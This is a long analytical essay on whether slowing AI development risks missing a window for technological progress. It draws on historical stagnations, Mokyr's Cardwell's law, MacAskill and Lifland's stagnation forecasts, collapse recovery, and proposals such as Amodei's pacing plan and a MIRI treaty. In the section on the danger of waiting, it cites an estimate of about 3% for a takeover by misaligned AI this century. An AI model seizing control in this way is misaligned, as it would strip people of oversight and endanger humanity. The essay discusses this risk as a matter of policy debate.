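Historians date the Islamic slowdown anywhere from the twelfth century to the fifteenth. The date matters because it rules out some explanations. If the slowdown began in the twelfth century, the Mongol sack of Baghdad in 1258 cannot have started it, though it may have made it worse. If progress slowed only after 1400, both the sack and the Crusades, which began in 1096, look too early to be the main cause. Astronomers were still doing important work at Maragha and Samarkand long after Baghdad fell, which favours a later date, at least for astronomy.

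A third explanation is cultural. In *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (1997), the economic historian Joel Mokyr cites Bernard Lewis's observation that the Islamic term for innovation, *bidaa*, came to have connotations similar to those of "heresy" in the West. Lewis thought that such changes explained much of the technological slowdown after 1400. Mokyr thinks an established elite can use culture to make its position harder to challenge, but he does not conclude that any religion is inherently hostile to technology. By 1400, translators in Spain and Italy had put much of Arabic science into Latin, and European scholars were building on it.

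In Song China, ironmakers switched from charcoal to coal centuries before Britain's Industrial Revolution. The most obvious explanation of why this progress did not last is invasion, since the Jurchen took the north in 1127 and the Mongols conquered the rest by 1279. Other historians point to cheap labour, which gave employers little reason to want machines, or to the centralised rule of later dynasties. Song China itself gives some reason to doubt the last explanation. It was one of the most inventive societies of its time, even though Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, lists it with the Soviet Union among states that partly controlled which techniques producers used. Growth also returned to China later, and Goldstone includes the Qing dynasty (1644–1912) among his periods of growth.

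The Dutch episode was the shortest. In one reconstruction of Holland's national accounts, income per person peaked in the 1590s and then gently declined. It recovered only in part, and only because the population later shrank. Historians blame expensive wars with England and France, trade barriers put up by larger neighbours, and the limits of wind and peat energy. Goldstone's work supports the energy explanation, because he considers fossil-fuel engines one of the things that set later growth apart. Technological leadership passed to Britain, and the Netherlands industrialised in the nineteenth century.

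### The end of the Ming voyages

Between 1405 and 1433, Admiral Zheng He led seven Chinese fleets into the Indian Ocean, some of which reached East Africa. The Ming court then ended the voyages. *Why safety is not safe* uses this as its main example of a civilisation that lost its future.

Historians broadly agree on the immediate causes but not on their relative importance. The voyages were expensive and did more to display imperial power than to earn money. Many scholar-officials opposed them, partly because the court eunuchs, their political rivals, ran them. The Mongol threat in the north also drew money and attention to land defences, especially after the court moved its main capital to Beijing.

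The end of the Ming voyages had narrower effects than is popularly believed. The fleets followed sea routes that merchants already knew, and there is no good evidence that they would have gone on to the Americas. The Ming ban on private overseas trade was older than the voyages, and the court relaxed it in 1567. Chinese merchants kept sailing to South-East Asia, legally or not. Commerce at home expanded in the sixteenth century, and China was still one of the world's leading manufacturers in the seventeenth. The episode shows that a government can give up an impressive technology within a few decades for political reasons, but it is poor evidence that giving up one technology brings general stagnation.

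### Cardwell's law

The British historian Donald Cardwell observed that no society stays technologically creative for long. Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, named this Cardwell's law and proposed a mechanism for it.

New technology almost always makes somebody worse off. It can make a skill worthless or a factory obsolete, and the people who lose in the market have good reason to resist it in other ways. Mokyr describes how they have used licences, safety rules, tariffs, strikes and arson. In 1561, a coppersmith in Nuremberg invented a better lathe. The city council, influenced by the red-metal turners' guild, made him promise not to sell it outside his own craft. Strong resistance also discourages people from inventing at all.

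Printing shows how earlier success can lead to stagnation when the people who gained from one invention oppose the next. The scribes' guilds fought the printing press in the 1460s and soon lost. The printers then formed far more powerful guilds, which kept printing technology almost unchanged until the Industrial Revolution. As late as 1772, the master printers of Basel used the law to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts.

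Resistance to new technology tends to succeed when the losses fall on a small, organised group and the gains are spread thinly over many consumers. Its success also depends heavily on the government. In 1809, after fierce lobbying on both sides, the British Parliament repealed a 1551 law against gig mills, machines for finishing woollen cloth. Mokyr thinks Britain led the Industrial Revolution partly because its government consistently sided with innovators. After 1850, unions resisted new machines, schools taught less respect for technology, and the government did little to help innovators. Within two generations, Britain went from leading the world in industry to following other countries. Mokyr says it would be an exaggeration to call resistance the only cause of this decline, or even the most important one.

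Mokyr also writes the decision to adopt a technology as a formula:

*G* = *a* × *G*ₘ + *β* × *G*_d + (1 − *a* − *β*) × *G*ᵥ

Each *G* on the right is a decision to adopt (1) or reject (0). The market makes the first, an authorised body such as a parliament or court makes the second, and voters make the third. The weights *a* and *β* can be read as the shares of cases that the market and the authorised body decide. A pure market economy has *a* = 1. People who expect to lose in the market have an incentive to reduce *a*, because changing the rules once saves them from fighting every later invention separately. Private firms may pass up technologies that need very large investments or coordination between companies, so Mokyr does not claim that the highest possible *a* produces the most progress.

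Most of the evidence for this mechanism consists of individual cases. Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, called the existing evidence "just anecdotal" and built a formal model of lobbying. Mokyr's examples include groups that failed, such as the British handloom weavers who rioted in the 1820s but did not slow the spread of the power loom. The cases show that organised groups can delay a technology, but not how often such groups end a whole period of progress.

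### Why competition between states might help

If Cardwell's law holds for every society, progress can continue only if it survives each society's decline. In *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress*, Mokyr (1994) studied this with a computer simulation in which pressure groups try to suppress inventions and institutions adapt to the outcome. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy always ended in permanent stagnation. When several economies competed, progress continued in the world as a whole, even though the law held for each economy.

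A simpler example shows why creativity is likely to last longer when there are more societies. Suppose a society has an even chance of stagnating in any century. If it is alone and cannot recover, it has a 1 in 32 chance of staying creative for five centuries. Now suppose there are ten societies, and a stagnant one recovers by the next century by copying a creative neighbour. If they stagnate independently, the chance that all ten stagnate in the same century is 1 in 1,024, so the chance that there is at least one creative society in every one of the five centuries is above 99%.

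Mokyr thinks Europe benefited from competition between its states. In a passage in SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell's Law* (2012), he argues that European rulers had to worry that a rival would adopt any invention they suppressed, and that inventors they treated badly would leave. He argues that large closed empires such as China, Russia and the Ottoman state faced less of this pressure and could not stay creative in the long run.

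Goldstone (2015), in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, objects that Mokyr's view reasons backwards from a known result. South and South-East Asia also had rival states that fought for centuries, but modern growth did not begin there. War destroys capital and raises taxes. If China or India had industrialised first, Goldstone writes, historians could easily have explained that wasteful competition held Europe back while large, peaceful empires enjoyed low taxes and wide markets. Supporting Mokyr's view would require adding up all the costs of military competition and showing that the gains were larger and would not have come without it.

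This is a strong objection to the view that competition explains why modern growth began in Europe. It is a weaker objection to the claim that progress is safer when many governments decide separately which technologies to allow. That claim requires only that some societies continue when others stop, and all four episodes fit it.

### Is the industrial era another efflorescence?

Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors often knew that a technique worked but not why, which made it hard to improve. Mokyr attributes modern growth to science and technology beginning to advance each other. His Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2025), traces one such loop. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, Otto von Guericke built a vacuum pump, and this work led to the steam engine. Later, better microscopes let scientists see bacteria, and X-ray crystallography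 helped them find the structure of DNA.

If this account is right, we may learn little about the present period of progress from older ones. Goldstone also thinks growth since 1800 differs in kind from earlier growth. He attributes it to fossil-fuel engines, the use of experimental science in production, and a large class of craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood mechanics. Income per person in Britain and Sweden has grown by about 1.5% a year for two centuries, already longer than the few generations Caprettini describes.

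Mokyr believes that the conditions for progress are stronger today than ever. He accepts that the easiest inventions may be gone but argues that science keeps providing better tools for making the harder ones. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling even with such tools in use, so better tools do not remove the need for more researchers. Mokyr is also far from certain that progress will continue. In the lecture he names populism, hostility to immigrants, economic nationalism and misinformation as dangers, and he considers human stupidity a more serious obstacle than an ageing population. He would therefore look for the end of the window in politics rather than in the birth statistics that Jones and Hanson would watch.

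### What the era's age can tell us

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) proposed a way to estimate how long something will last from its age alone. The method assumes that people are observing it at no special point in its life, so the fraction of its total lifetime that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. There is a 95% chance that this fraction lies between 0.025 and 0.975. At the lower end, one fortieth of the lifetime is over and the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the upper end, only one fortieth remains and the future is 1/39 as long as the past. Therefore, with 95% confidence,

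past / 39 < future < 39 × past

For an industrial era that is 250 years old, the interval runs from about 6 to 9,750 more years. Under the same assumption, the probability that the era ends within the next *T* years is *T* / (*T* + 250), or about 4% for the next decade and 29% for the next century. These estimates are compatible both with Hanson's deadline and with a window that stays open for thousands of years.

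Gott describes a test of the method in New Scientist. In 1993, three mathematicians applied it to Britain's Conservative government, which had been in power for 14 years. They predicted that it would last between 4.3 months and 546 years more, and it lost power about three and a half years later. The prediction was correct, but almost any result would have confirmed it. A Greek who applied the formula in 550 BCE, 250 years into that efflorescence, would have predicted that it would last another 6 to 9,750 years, and it lasted about 250 more.

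The formula also uses nothing known about the subject except its age, so it gives a 90-year-old person an even chance of reaching 180. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* argues that Gott's method contains some truth but can't predict everything. The method is most reasonable when people know nothing about how long similar things last, but they do know something about earlier periods of growth.

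Using that knowledge requires choosing which earlier periods are similar, known as the reference class. The classicist Richard Seaford, in a review of Ober's book on Greece, treats the modern period as another efflorescence and asks whether it is temporary, as all the earlier ones were. If it belongs with the four episodes above, its prospects look limited. The Dutch episode ended well before its 250th year, and the other three lasted another 70 to 400 years beyond that age. But those four are famous partly because they rose and fell, so a list of them excludes any progress that lasted. Someone who compares industry to farming, which people have practised for more than 10,000 years, would expect industry to last much longer. If Goldstone is right that growth since 1800 is unique, the reference class contains only that growth, which has not yet ended.

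Whether we count by country or worldwide matters just as much. Britain led the industrial era and then lost its lead, as Cardwell's law would predict, but the era continued, led by Germany and the United States. The industrial era is therefore a series of fairly short episodes if we count by country, but if we count it as one worldwide process, there is no finished predecessor to compare it with.

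### If no society is left to carry on

The four episodes support the observation in *Why safety is not safe* that when one civilisation faltered, another carried on, although the next one could be slow to take over. If Ober's estimates are right, living standards in Greece took more than 2,000 years to recover. In Mokyr's simulation, an economy with no competitors always stagnated, which gives some support to the concern in the post about a world without outsiders.

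Today's world probably doesn't resemble that single economy. Countries share markets and scientific journals, but they still have separate governments, and Mokyr describes the world as politically fragmented and becoming more so. He thinks this fragmentation can help progress, citing the American response to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, but he also considers it dangerous. Between 1500 and 2000, Europe had only 60 to 70 years without a major conflict, and rivalry between states led to the outbreak of the First World War in August 1914.

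Separate governments protect against stagnation only when its causes strike them separately. If one country bans a technology or lets its guilds block it, others can continue. Falling birth rates affect nearly every country at once, so the ten societies in the earlier example would no longer stagnate independently, and their number would protect them much less. A worldwide agreement to halt advanced AI would also deliberately stop every country at once, since it would fail if one carried on. But it would cover only one technology, and governments could still compete in all the others. Progress in general would suffer only if those other technologies could not keep advancing without AI, which in Jones's model becomes true once the number of human researchers is permanently shrinking.

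## If progress stopped worldwide, could it start again?

Progress could stop because civilisation stagnates but stays intact, or because it collapses and survivors have to rebuild industry before anyone can take research further. A stagnant world would mainly lack researchers or the will to support them, while a collapsed one might also lack fuel, metal and practical skills. If recovery is likely in both cases, missing the window would delay most of the benefits of further progress but permanently lose few of them.

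### Ways out of stagnation

If progress stops because the population is shrinking, people could restart it by having more children. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that innovation would resume only well after fertility rises again, plausibly many centuries later. The lag arises because the population has to grow back. At 0.5% growth a year, a population of one billion would take about 420 years to return to eight billion.

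Fertility has recovered before. In England and Wales it fell to about 1.7 births per woman in 1933, well below replacement, and then rose to 2.9 by 1964. But it has been below replacement again since the 1970s. Governments that try to raise births have had less success. Hungary has spent heavily on family benefits, and its fertility rose from about 1.2 in 2011 to 1.6 in 2021, but by 2024 it had fallen to about 1.4.

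The philosopher William MacAskill points out a further difficulty in the end notes to *What We Owe The Future*, his 2022 book on how people today can influence the distant future. A country that raised its birth rate would wait hundreds of years for the extra inventions to make it richer, so its people would need a reason other than economic gain to have larger families.

Religious groups often have such reasons. A group of one million people that doubled every 25 years would number a billion after 250 years, even if the rest of the population shrank. But this requires most of the children to stay in the group and have large families. If each woman has six children and only 30% of them keep to the group's way of life, the next generation has 1.8 members per woman, too few to replace their parents, and the group shrinks. Arenberg and colleagues, whom MacAskill cites, make this point and add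 that fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too.

Conversion can make a group grow without adding to the population. In 1984 the sociologist Rodney Stark predicted that the Mormons would soon have a worldwide following comparable to that of Islam or Buddhism. The notes to What We Owe The Future explain that his forecast relied more on missionaries than on births, and that most Mormons at the time were converts. Converts help reverse a worldwide population decline only if they have more children than they otherwise would.

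Even a group that repopulated the world might not restart research. The Amish have large families, but their children usually leave school at about 14. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right that long education and formal careers keep births low, the groups that grow fastest may be those that avoid both. To restart research, their descendants would have to accept longer education without also adopting small families.

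Stagnation might instead come from politics or culture, as Mokyr fears. In that case only one country has to change, and it can begin with whatever researchers it has. MacAskill thinks AGI could make a set of values permanent, but a stagnant world would not have AGI, since AGI would have ended the stagnation. He therefore expects cultures to keep changing over thousands of years until one restarts growth, though he worries about a single global culture hostile to science.

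Progress might also slow greatly without stopping. *This can go on pt 1 the simmer scenario*, a post on the Progress Forum, describes growth of 0.2% a year for 25,000 years, which would multiply income by about 5 × 10²¹. A steady population could not sustain that rate in Jones's semi-endogenous model, in which ideas become harder to find. If research effort stayed at today's level, growth that began at 2% would fall to 0.2% after 150 years and keep falling. After 25,000 years, people would be about 11 times as rich as today.

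A Happier World's video summary of MacAskill's chapter on stagnation illustrates the same slowdown with a slightly more optimistic assumption, that each doubling of technology takes four times as much research as the one before. If a fixed workforce needs ten years for one doubling, it needs 40 for the next, then 160, 640 and 2,560.

In these models, the time needed for a given advance is inversely proportional to the size of the research workforce. Jones's formula gives about 117 years for today's research effort to double income from its present level, and about 1,170 years for a tenth of that effort. A population that settled at 800 million would therefore still reach any discovery that today's population could, but would take ten times as long. The window would never have closed for a technology that needs only a little more knowledge than people have now, though the wait for one that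 needs several more doublings of income could exceed recorded history.

### How likely is stagnation, and how long would it last?

MacAskill considers stagnation the most likely of four courses the world could take before 2100. In the notes to What We Owe The Future, he gives it a 35% chance, compared with 30% for accelerating growth, 25% for continued growth of 2 to 4% a year, and 10% for a catastrophe that kills billions of people. He describes these estimates as extraordinarily uncertain and expected to disagree with several of them by the time the book came out. He defines the stagnation scenario as somewhat slower growth "tending towards stagnation", which covers more than a complete halt, so the chance that the window closes altogether must be lower than 35%.

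On how long stagnation would last, MacAskill gives an illustration in the main text of the book. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it lasts a couple of centuries and a 10% chance that it lasts ten thousand years. The expected length is then

0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years

The 10% chance that stagnation lasts ten thousand years contributes 1,000 of those years, so the estimate depends almost entirely on it. Bad luck alone could not justify so high a figure. If stagnant worlds had a constant chance of recovering each year, and 90% recovered within two centuries, the chance of one stagnating for ten thousand years would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. The 10% must therefore represent worlds in which something keeps preventing recovery. MacAskill suggests a uniform global culture, a population too small for any one country to restart progress, or a series of catastrophes that repeatedly set people back.

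Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the book in 2022, thinks it greatly overstates the danger. He puts the chance of stagnation this century at 5%. He and four other members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, gave estimates from 1% to 10%, and their pooled estimate was also 5%. Lifland expects a stagnation to last about 600 years on average and gives less than a 2% chance that it would last 10,000 years. Because his probability is seven times lower than MacAskill's and his expected duration about 1.5 times shorter, he concludes that MacAskill overestimates the resulting extinction risk roughly tenfold.

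Most of this disagreement is about AI. Lifland gives an 80% chance that people will build transformative AI by 2100, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He infers from MacAskill's figures that MacAskill's estimate is about 33%. The chance of a century without such AI is therefore 67% for MacAskill and 20% for Lifland. To reach their overall estimates of 35% and 5%, MacAskill must put the chance of stagnation in a century without transformative AI at about 52%, and Lifland at 25%. Replacing only MacAskill's estimate for AI with Lifland's would lower his overall estimate from 35% to about 10%, while replacing only his estimate for stagnation without AI would lower it to about 17%.

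| Chance of no transformative AI by 2100 | Chance of stagnation without it | Overall chance of stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (MacAskill) | 52% (MacAskill) | 35% |
| 67% (MacAskill) | 25% (Lifland) | 17% |
| 20% (Lifland) | 52% (MacAskill) | 10% |
| 20% (Lifland) | 25% (Lifland) | 5% |

AI has advanced quickly since both men wrote, which favours Lifland's view of when transformative AI will arrive. But his 5% estimate is less reassuring about a very long halt to AI development, because it is low mainly on the assumption that transformative AI will arrive. If governments prevented that this century, the relevant figure would be nearer his 25%. Even that could be too high, since it describes worlds in which AI proved too difficult or too slow to build, and other research would probably be going badly there too.

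Lifland expects less stagnation than MacAskill even without AI. Human cloning and genetic enhancement are already feasible or close to it, and he thinks some country would break the taboo against them if stagnation threatened, since the first to succeed could become a world power. MacAskill acknowledges this possibility and quotes Mu-Ming Poo, who helped clone monkeys, as seeing no technical barrier to cloning people. Still, someone would have to raise the clones for at least two decades before they could work as researchers.

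Lifland also doubts that research has become as unproductive as MacAskill believes. According to the notes to What We Owe The Future, research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity has grown at a roughly steady rate, so each unit of effort now yields 1/500 as much growth. Lifland accepts the growth in effort but thinks official statistics miss much of what the internet has added. He thinks the true pace of progress may have risen between fivefold and fiftyfold, in which case research productivity would have fallen by a factor of only 10 to 100. MacAskill anticipated this objection and replies that older statistics missed at least as much, including the value of the telephone, electric light and running water.

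MacAskill's reply seems stronger, because unmeasured gains change the trend only if they have grown over time. But Lifland makes a good case about how long stagnation would last. He gives less than a 5% chance that the world's culture would become uniform and stay so for thousands of years, particularly because a stagnant world would lack new technology for enforcing uniformity. If cultures remain varied, some are likely to keep having many children, which also makes endless population decline less likely. MacAskill's cultural and demographic explanations for a very long stagnation are therefore not independent. Lifland finds repeated catastrophes the most plausible explanation. As he points out, the best protection against them would be prevention or refuges, not faster technological progress.

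### Does industrial civilisation get only one chance?

In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), the British astronomer Fred Hoyle argued that an industrial civilisation that collapsed could not be replaced, because humanity had used up, or soon would, the coal, oil and high-grade ores needed to build one. Without them, he thought, no species, however capable, could climb from primitive conditions to advanced technology, so each planet would get only one chance.

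Hoyle's argument holds better for fuel than for metal. Burning coal uses it up, but mining iron only moves it from the ground into bridges, cars and buildings. Survivors could take much of their metal from ruins. Modern reinforced concrete begins to deteriorate after about twenty years, according to the notes to What We Owe The Future. As it crumbles, it exposes the steel inside, though the steel also starts to rust. Rust is iron oxide, the same kind of compound as iron ore, so smiths could smelt it again. Aluminium lasts much better than steel, and melting scrap aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to produce the metal from ore.

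This answer to Hoyle is weaker over very long periods. He was thinking partly of another intelligent species that might succeed humans. After millions of years, ruins would be buried or scattered, and their metal might be of little use to such a species. People rebuilding within a few centuries would find far more usable metal.

Survivors would also have books. Even if a nuclear war destroyed every country allied to a nuclear power, about 230,000 libraries would remain in countries such as Mexico, Indonesia and South Africa. A pandemic would leave every library standing. These books would give survivors a large advantage over the first societies to industrialise, which had to discover that steam engines were possible. MacAskill admits that nobody knows how long other societies would have taken to industrialise on their own. People in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500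 and were not close to industrialising. But he thinks people who already know about industrial processes would face fewer obstacles.

Libraries preserve instructions better than skill. MacAskill's notes describe the loss of techniques in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. Its people gradually made fewer bone tools and had stopped by about 3,500 years ago. Some Tasmanians had once eaten a lot of fish, but when James Cook's men offered fresh fish in 1777, the islanders reacted with disgust. The Tasmanians had no writing, so their case is weak evidence about how well books would preserve skills. But it suggests that a small, isolated population can lose techniques its ancestors used every day. If survivors could not practise metalworking or chemistry for several generations, their descendants might find the manuals hard to follow.

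After a catastrophe, progress could restart only if some people survived. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated in 2019 that an all-out nuclear war between Russia and NATO would kill 51 million people directly, less than 1% of humanity, though a nuclear winter could starve many more. In 2020 she examined collapses that killed between half of all people and 99.99% of them. Even in the worst case, which would leave about 800,000 people, she thought the survivors were unlikely to die out within a generation. They would have tools and stored food meant for a population 10,000 times as large, which would give them some time to learn to farm.

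Rodriguez's conclusion is about survival, which is easier than rebuilding industry. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BCE. MacAskill repeats a warning from his colleague Matthew van der Merwe that a society built for billions of people might not function with 80 million, even though the world once did. By analogy, MacAskill was healthy at twenty kilograms when he was six, but he would die if his weight dropped to that now.

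Past recoveries from disaster are encouraging, but most had outside help. Hiroshima had between 255,000 and 343,000 inhabitants before the atomic bomb and 357,000 ten years after it, but the rest of Japan and the world still had factories and food. Rome had less help when its empire fell. The city had about a million people at its height and did not exceed that figure again until the 1930s.

### Would there be enough fuel?

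The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a handbook for rebuilding civilisation, argued in a 2015 essay that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at the least, but not impossible. Rivers and wind can drive machines and generate electricity. Coal is harder to replace as a source of heat, because making steel, glass and cement requires very high temperatures. Charcoal can produce them, and Brazil still uses it to make iron, but it requires large areas of forest. A rebuilt society that depended on charcoal would probably begin with industry in a few well-wooded regions and would struggle to expand it.

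Some countries have industrialised with little coal. The notes to What We Owe The Future mention Argentina and Brazil, which initially relied mainly on hydropower, oil and gas, and the Philippines, which relied on oil. These examples show that a modern economy can run on other energy sources, but not that people could build one from nothing, because all three countries could import machinery from places that had already industrialised with coal.

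Survivors may still have coal, because a great deal of it lies near the surface, where people can dig it up without deep mines or powerful pumps. MacAskill's notes list the amounts in exajoules (one exajoule is the energy in about 35 million tonnes of good coal).

| Coal or fossil fuel | Energy (exajoules) |
|---|---|
| Coal left in one American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle | 24 |
| World use, 1800–1850 | 44 |
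| World use of fossil fuels, 1800–1980 | 7,400 |
| Surface coal reserves left in 2010 | 7,800 |

(MacAskill describes the 44 exajoules as all the energy that the world used between 1800 and 1850, but the figure fits coal alone, since people burned far more energy than that as wood.)

A single mine therefore holds more than half as much energy as the coal that powered the first half of the nineteenth century. The world has burned roughly 160 exajoules of coal a year since 2010. Even if all of it had come from surface mines, about 5,200 exajoules of surface coal would remain, more than a hundred times what people used between 1800 and 1850, so Hoyle's claim is premature. But reserves are unevenly spread, and survivors in a country without surface coal might be unable to reach any.

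Hoyle's warning could still come true. MacAskill estimates that surface coal will last at least 50 to 300 years, depending on the region, and probably longer. A civilisation that stagnated for several centuries and kept burning coal could exhaust the most accessible deposits, and survivors of a later collapse would then be close to the position Hoyle described. A Happier World argues that if technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s, people would eventually have run out of fossil fuels without developing a replacement.

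MacAskill puts the chance of a collapse to preindustrial technology this century at about 1%. He is at least 95% confident that people would recover with today's resources, and less than 90% confident if they had used up the easily reached fossil fuels. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance of a collapse from which humanity never recovers:

1% × 5% = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, with today's resources

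1% × 10% = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, without the easy fuels

By his estimates, the true figure is at most 1 in 2,000 in the first case and more than 1 in 1,000 in the second. Losing the fuel would at least double the danger, but most collapses would still end in recovery. These are one philosopher's judgements, and there has been no earlier global collapse to check them against. The physical evidence supports them on one point, that shortages of metal and fuel would probably not prevent a recovery that began soon.

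A society that recovered might collapse again. Having collapsed once, it would have reason to think that advanced civilisations are more fragile than they seemed. MacAskill illustrates this with someone who is 90% sure that the chance of collapse in a century at our level of technology is 1%, and who gives the other 10% to the possibility that it is 40%. Overall this person expects a collapse with a probability of about 5%. If one happens, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that civilisation is the fragile kind:

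(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 82%

Once civilisation has recovered to the same level, the probability of a second collapse is therefore about 33%. MacAskill says that more realistic starting beliefs would produce a smaller change. Even so, a high chance of recovering from one collapse does not mean an equally high chance of reaching the technologies the first civilisation missed.

### The danger of waiting

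A window that reopens can still be costly, because a stagnant civilisation may die out first. Suppose, as before, that its chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, but that progress resumes after 300 years. The chance that it goes extinct before then is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

A longer stagnation raises the risk, though not in proportion to its average length. Using MacAskill's average of 1,180 years in the same formula gives a 69% chance of extinction. But his example does not describe a stagnation that lasts 1,180 years. It describes a 90% chance of 200 years and a 10% chance of 10,000, and those give

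0.9 × (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 26%

The result is almost the same as for 300 years. Using the average would greatly exaggerate the danger, because the civilisation would almost certainly have died out within the first few thousand years, and the years after that add little risk.

The assumed annual risk of 0.1% amounts to 9.5% a century, which is high compared with MacAskill's own estimates. In What We Owe The Future, he puts the chance that civilisation ends this century at between 0.1% and 1%, excluding a takeover by misaligned AI, which he puts at about 3%. The range that excludes AI takeover is the relevant one, because a stagnant world has no advanced AI. Ord gives a higher estimate, putting the existential risk from engineered pandemics alone at one in thirty this century. The annual risk might also fall over time.

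| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe over 300 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% a year throughout | 26% |
| Ord's 1 in 30 a century, engineered pandemics only | 10% |
| 0.1% in the first year, with the annual risk then falling by 1% a year | 9% |
| MacAskill's 1% a century | 3% |
| MacAskill's 0.1% a century | 0.3% |

A stagnant world may also invent fewer new dangers. MacAskill attributes most of the risk of civilisation ending to engineered pathogens, automated weapons and technologies that do not yet exist. No one would invent those future technologies while progress was stopped, but people would still have nuclear weapons and much of the knowledge needed to engineer a pathogen.

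MacAskill replies that stagnation postpones the dangers of new technology without removing them. When progress resumes, people face the same dangers they would have faced without the interruption, in addition to the risks they lived through during the stagnant centuries. He therefore counts the risk during stagnation as purely additional, which is right if people emerge no better prepared than before. If they spent the time building institutions that made later technologies safer, that would offset some of the added risk. But centuries without progress could just as easily weaken those institutions.

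The risk of missing the window is a weaker reason not to slow AI if the window might reopen. Suppose that a slowdown makes missing the window one percentage point more likely. If the window never reopened, the chance of losing that progress permanently would also rise by one point. If the window were certain to reopen after 300 years, that chance would rise by about a quarter of a point at an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, and by no more than 0.03 points on MacAskill's estimates.

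This calculation assumes that the later civilisation would be an equally good replacement for the present one, which MacAskill does not think people can count on. A civilisation that recovered from a collapse would have very different values from today's, and the same might be true after a long stagnation if a few high-fertility groups had replaced most of the population. Their descendants might use advanced technology better or worse than people would today.

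## Are the proposed slowdowns long enough to miss the window?

A slowdown makes humanity miss the window only if it delays AI that would otherwise have arrived in time until after the window closes. Current proposals would delay advanced AI by a few months to several decades. Hanson's middle case leaves the equivalent of about 73 years of innovation, and on his assumptions a complete halt to AI research until 2040 would use up only about two of those years. But AI may have its own, shorter window, because the computing power behind its recent progress cannot keep growing at the present rate for many more years.

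### From a few months to no fixed end

The shortest proposed slowdowns come from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, though he does not want them to stop training models. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent it on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its builders intend. In 2023 he saw little sense in a slowdown, because models were still too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

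In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect. If companies applied the wait to every improvement from January 2027, AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work would arrive about 3.5 to 5 months later. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. Lifland wants companies to pause as soon as possible and then slow down for many years, because he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence.

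In July, Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, published a plan for such a slowdown. *AI 2040* (2026) describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In Axios' *First look*, co-author Thomas Larsen speaks of spreading the development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

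The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would move AI chips into data centres that both can inspect and agree on a ceiling on AI capabilities. They would raise the ceiling quickly in the early 2030s, then hold it at about the level of the greatest human minds while AI systems of that level work on alignment. In the scenario, these systems can soon do most white-collar jobs, and the economy grows by tens of per cent a year and eventually by more than 100%. Plan A would therefore delay AGI less than superintelligence, and AGI would still arrive by the mid-2030s. In Jones's model, AGI is enough to remove the limit that a shrinking population sets.

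The longest proposals come from people connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's governance team, would halt progress until developers can continue safely, "potentially decades". It would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵, a level that about 30 models had passed by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis. The team accepts that the agreement would give up some useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

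*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets an "unlimited duration", but the ban would not necessarily be permanent. The parties would review the treaty every three years, and any of them could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. The annotations cite the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which also had no end date and which the United States left in 2019.

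Other proposals are more about preparing for a slowdown than about how long it should last. For example, an open letter that prompted the debate in *The Pacing of the Frontier* calls for preparations in case AI companies need to slow down.

### What opponents say

Political opponents of a slowdown mostly talk about rivalry. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described the same call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Each side suspects that a slowdown would help the other.

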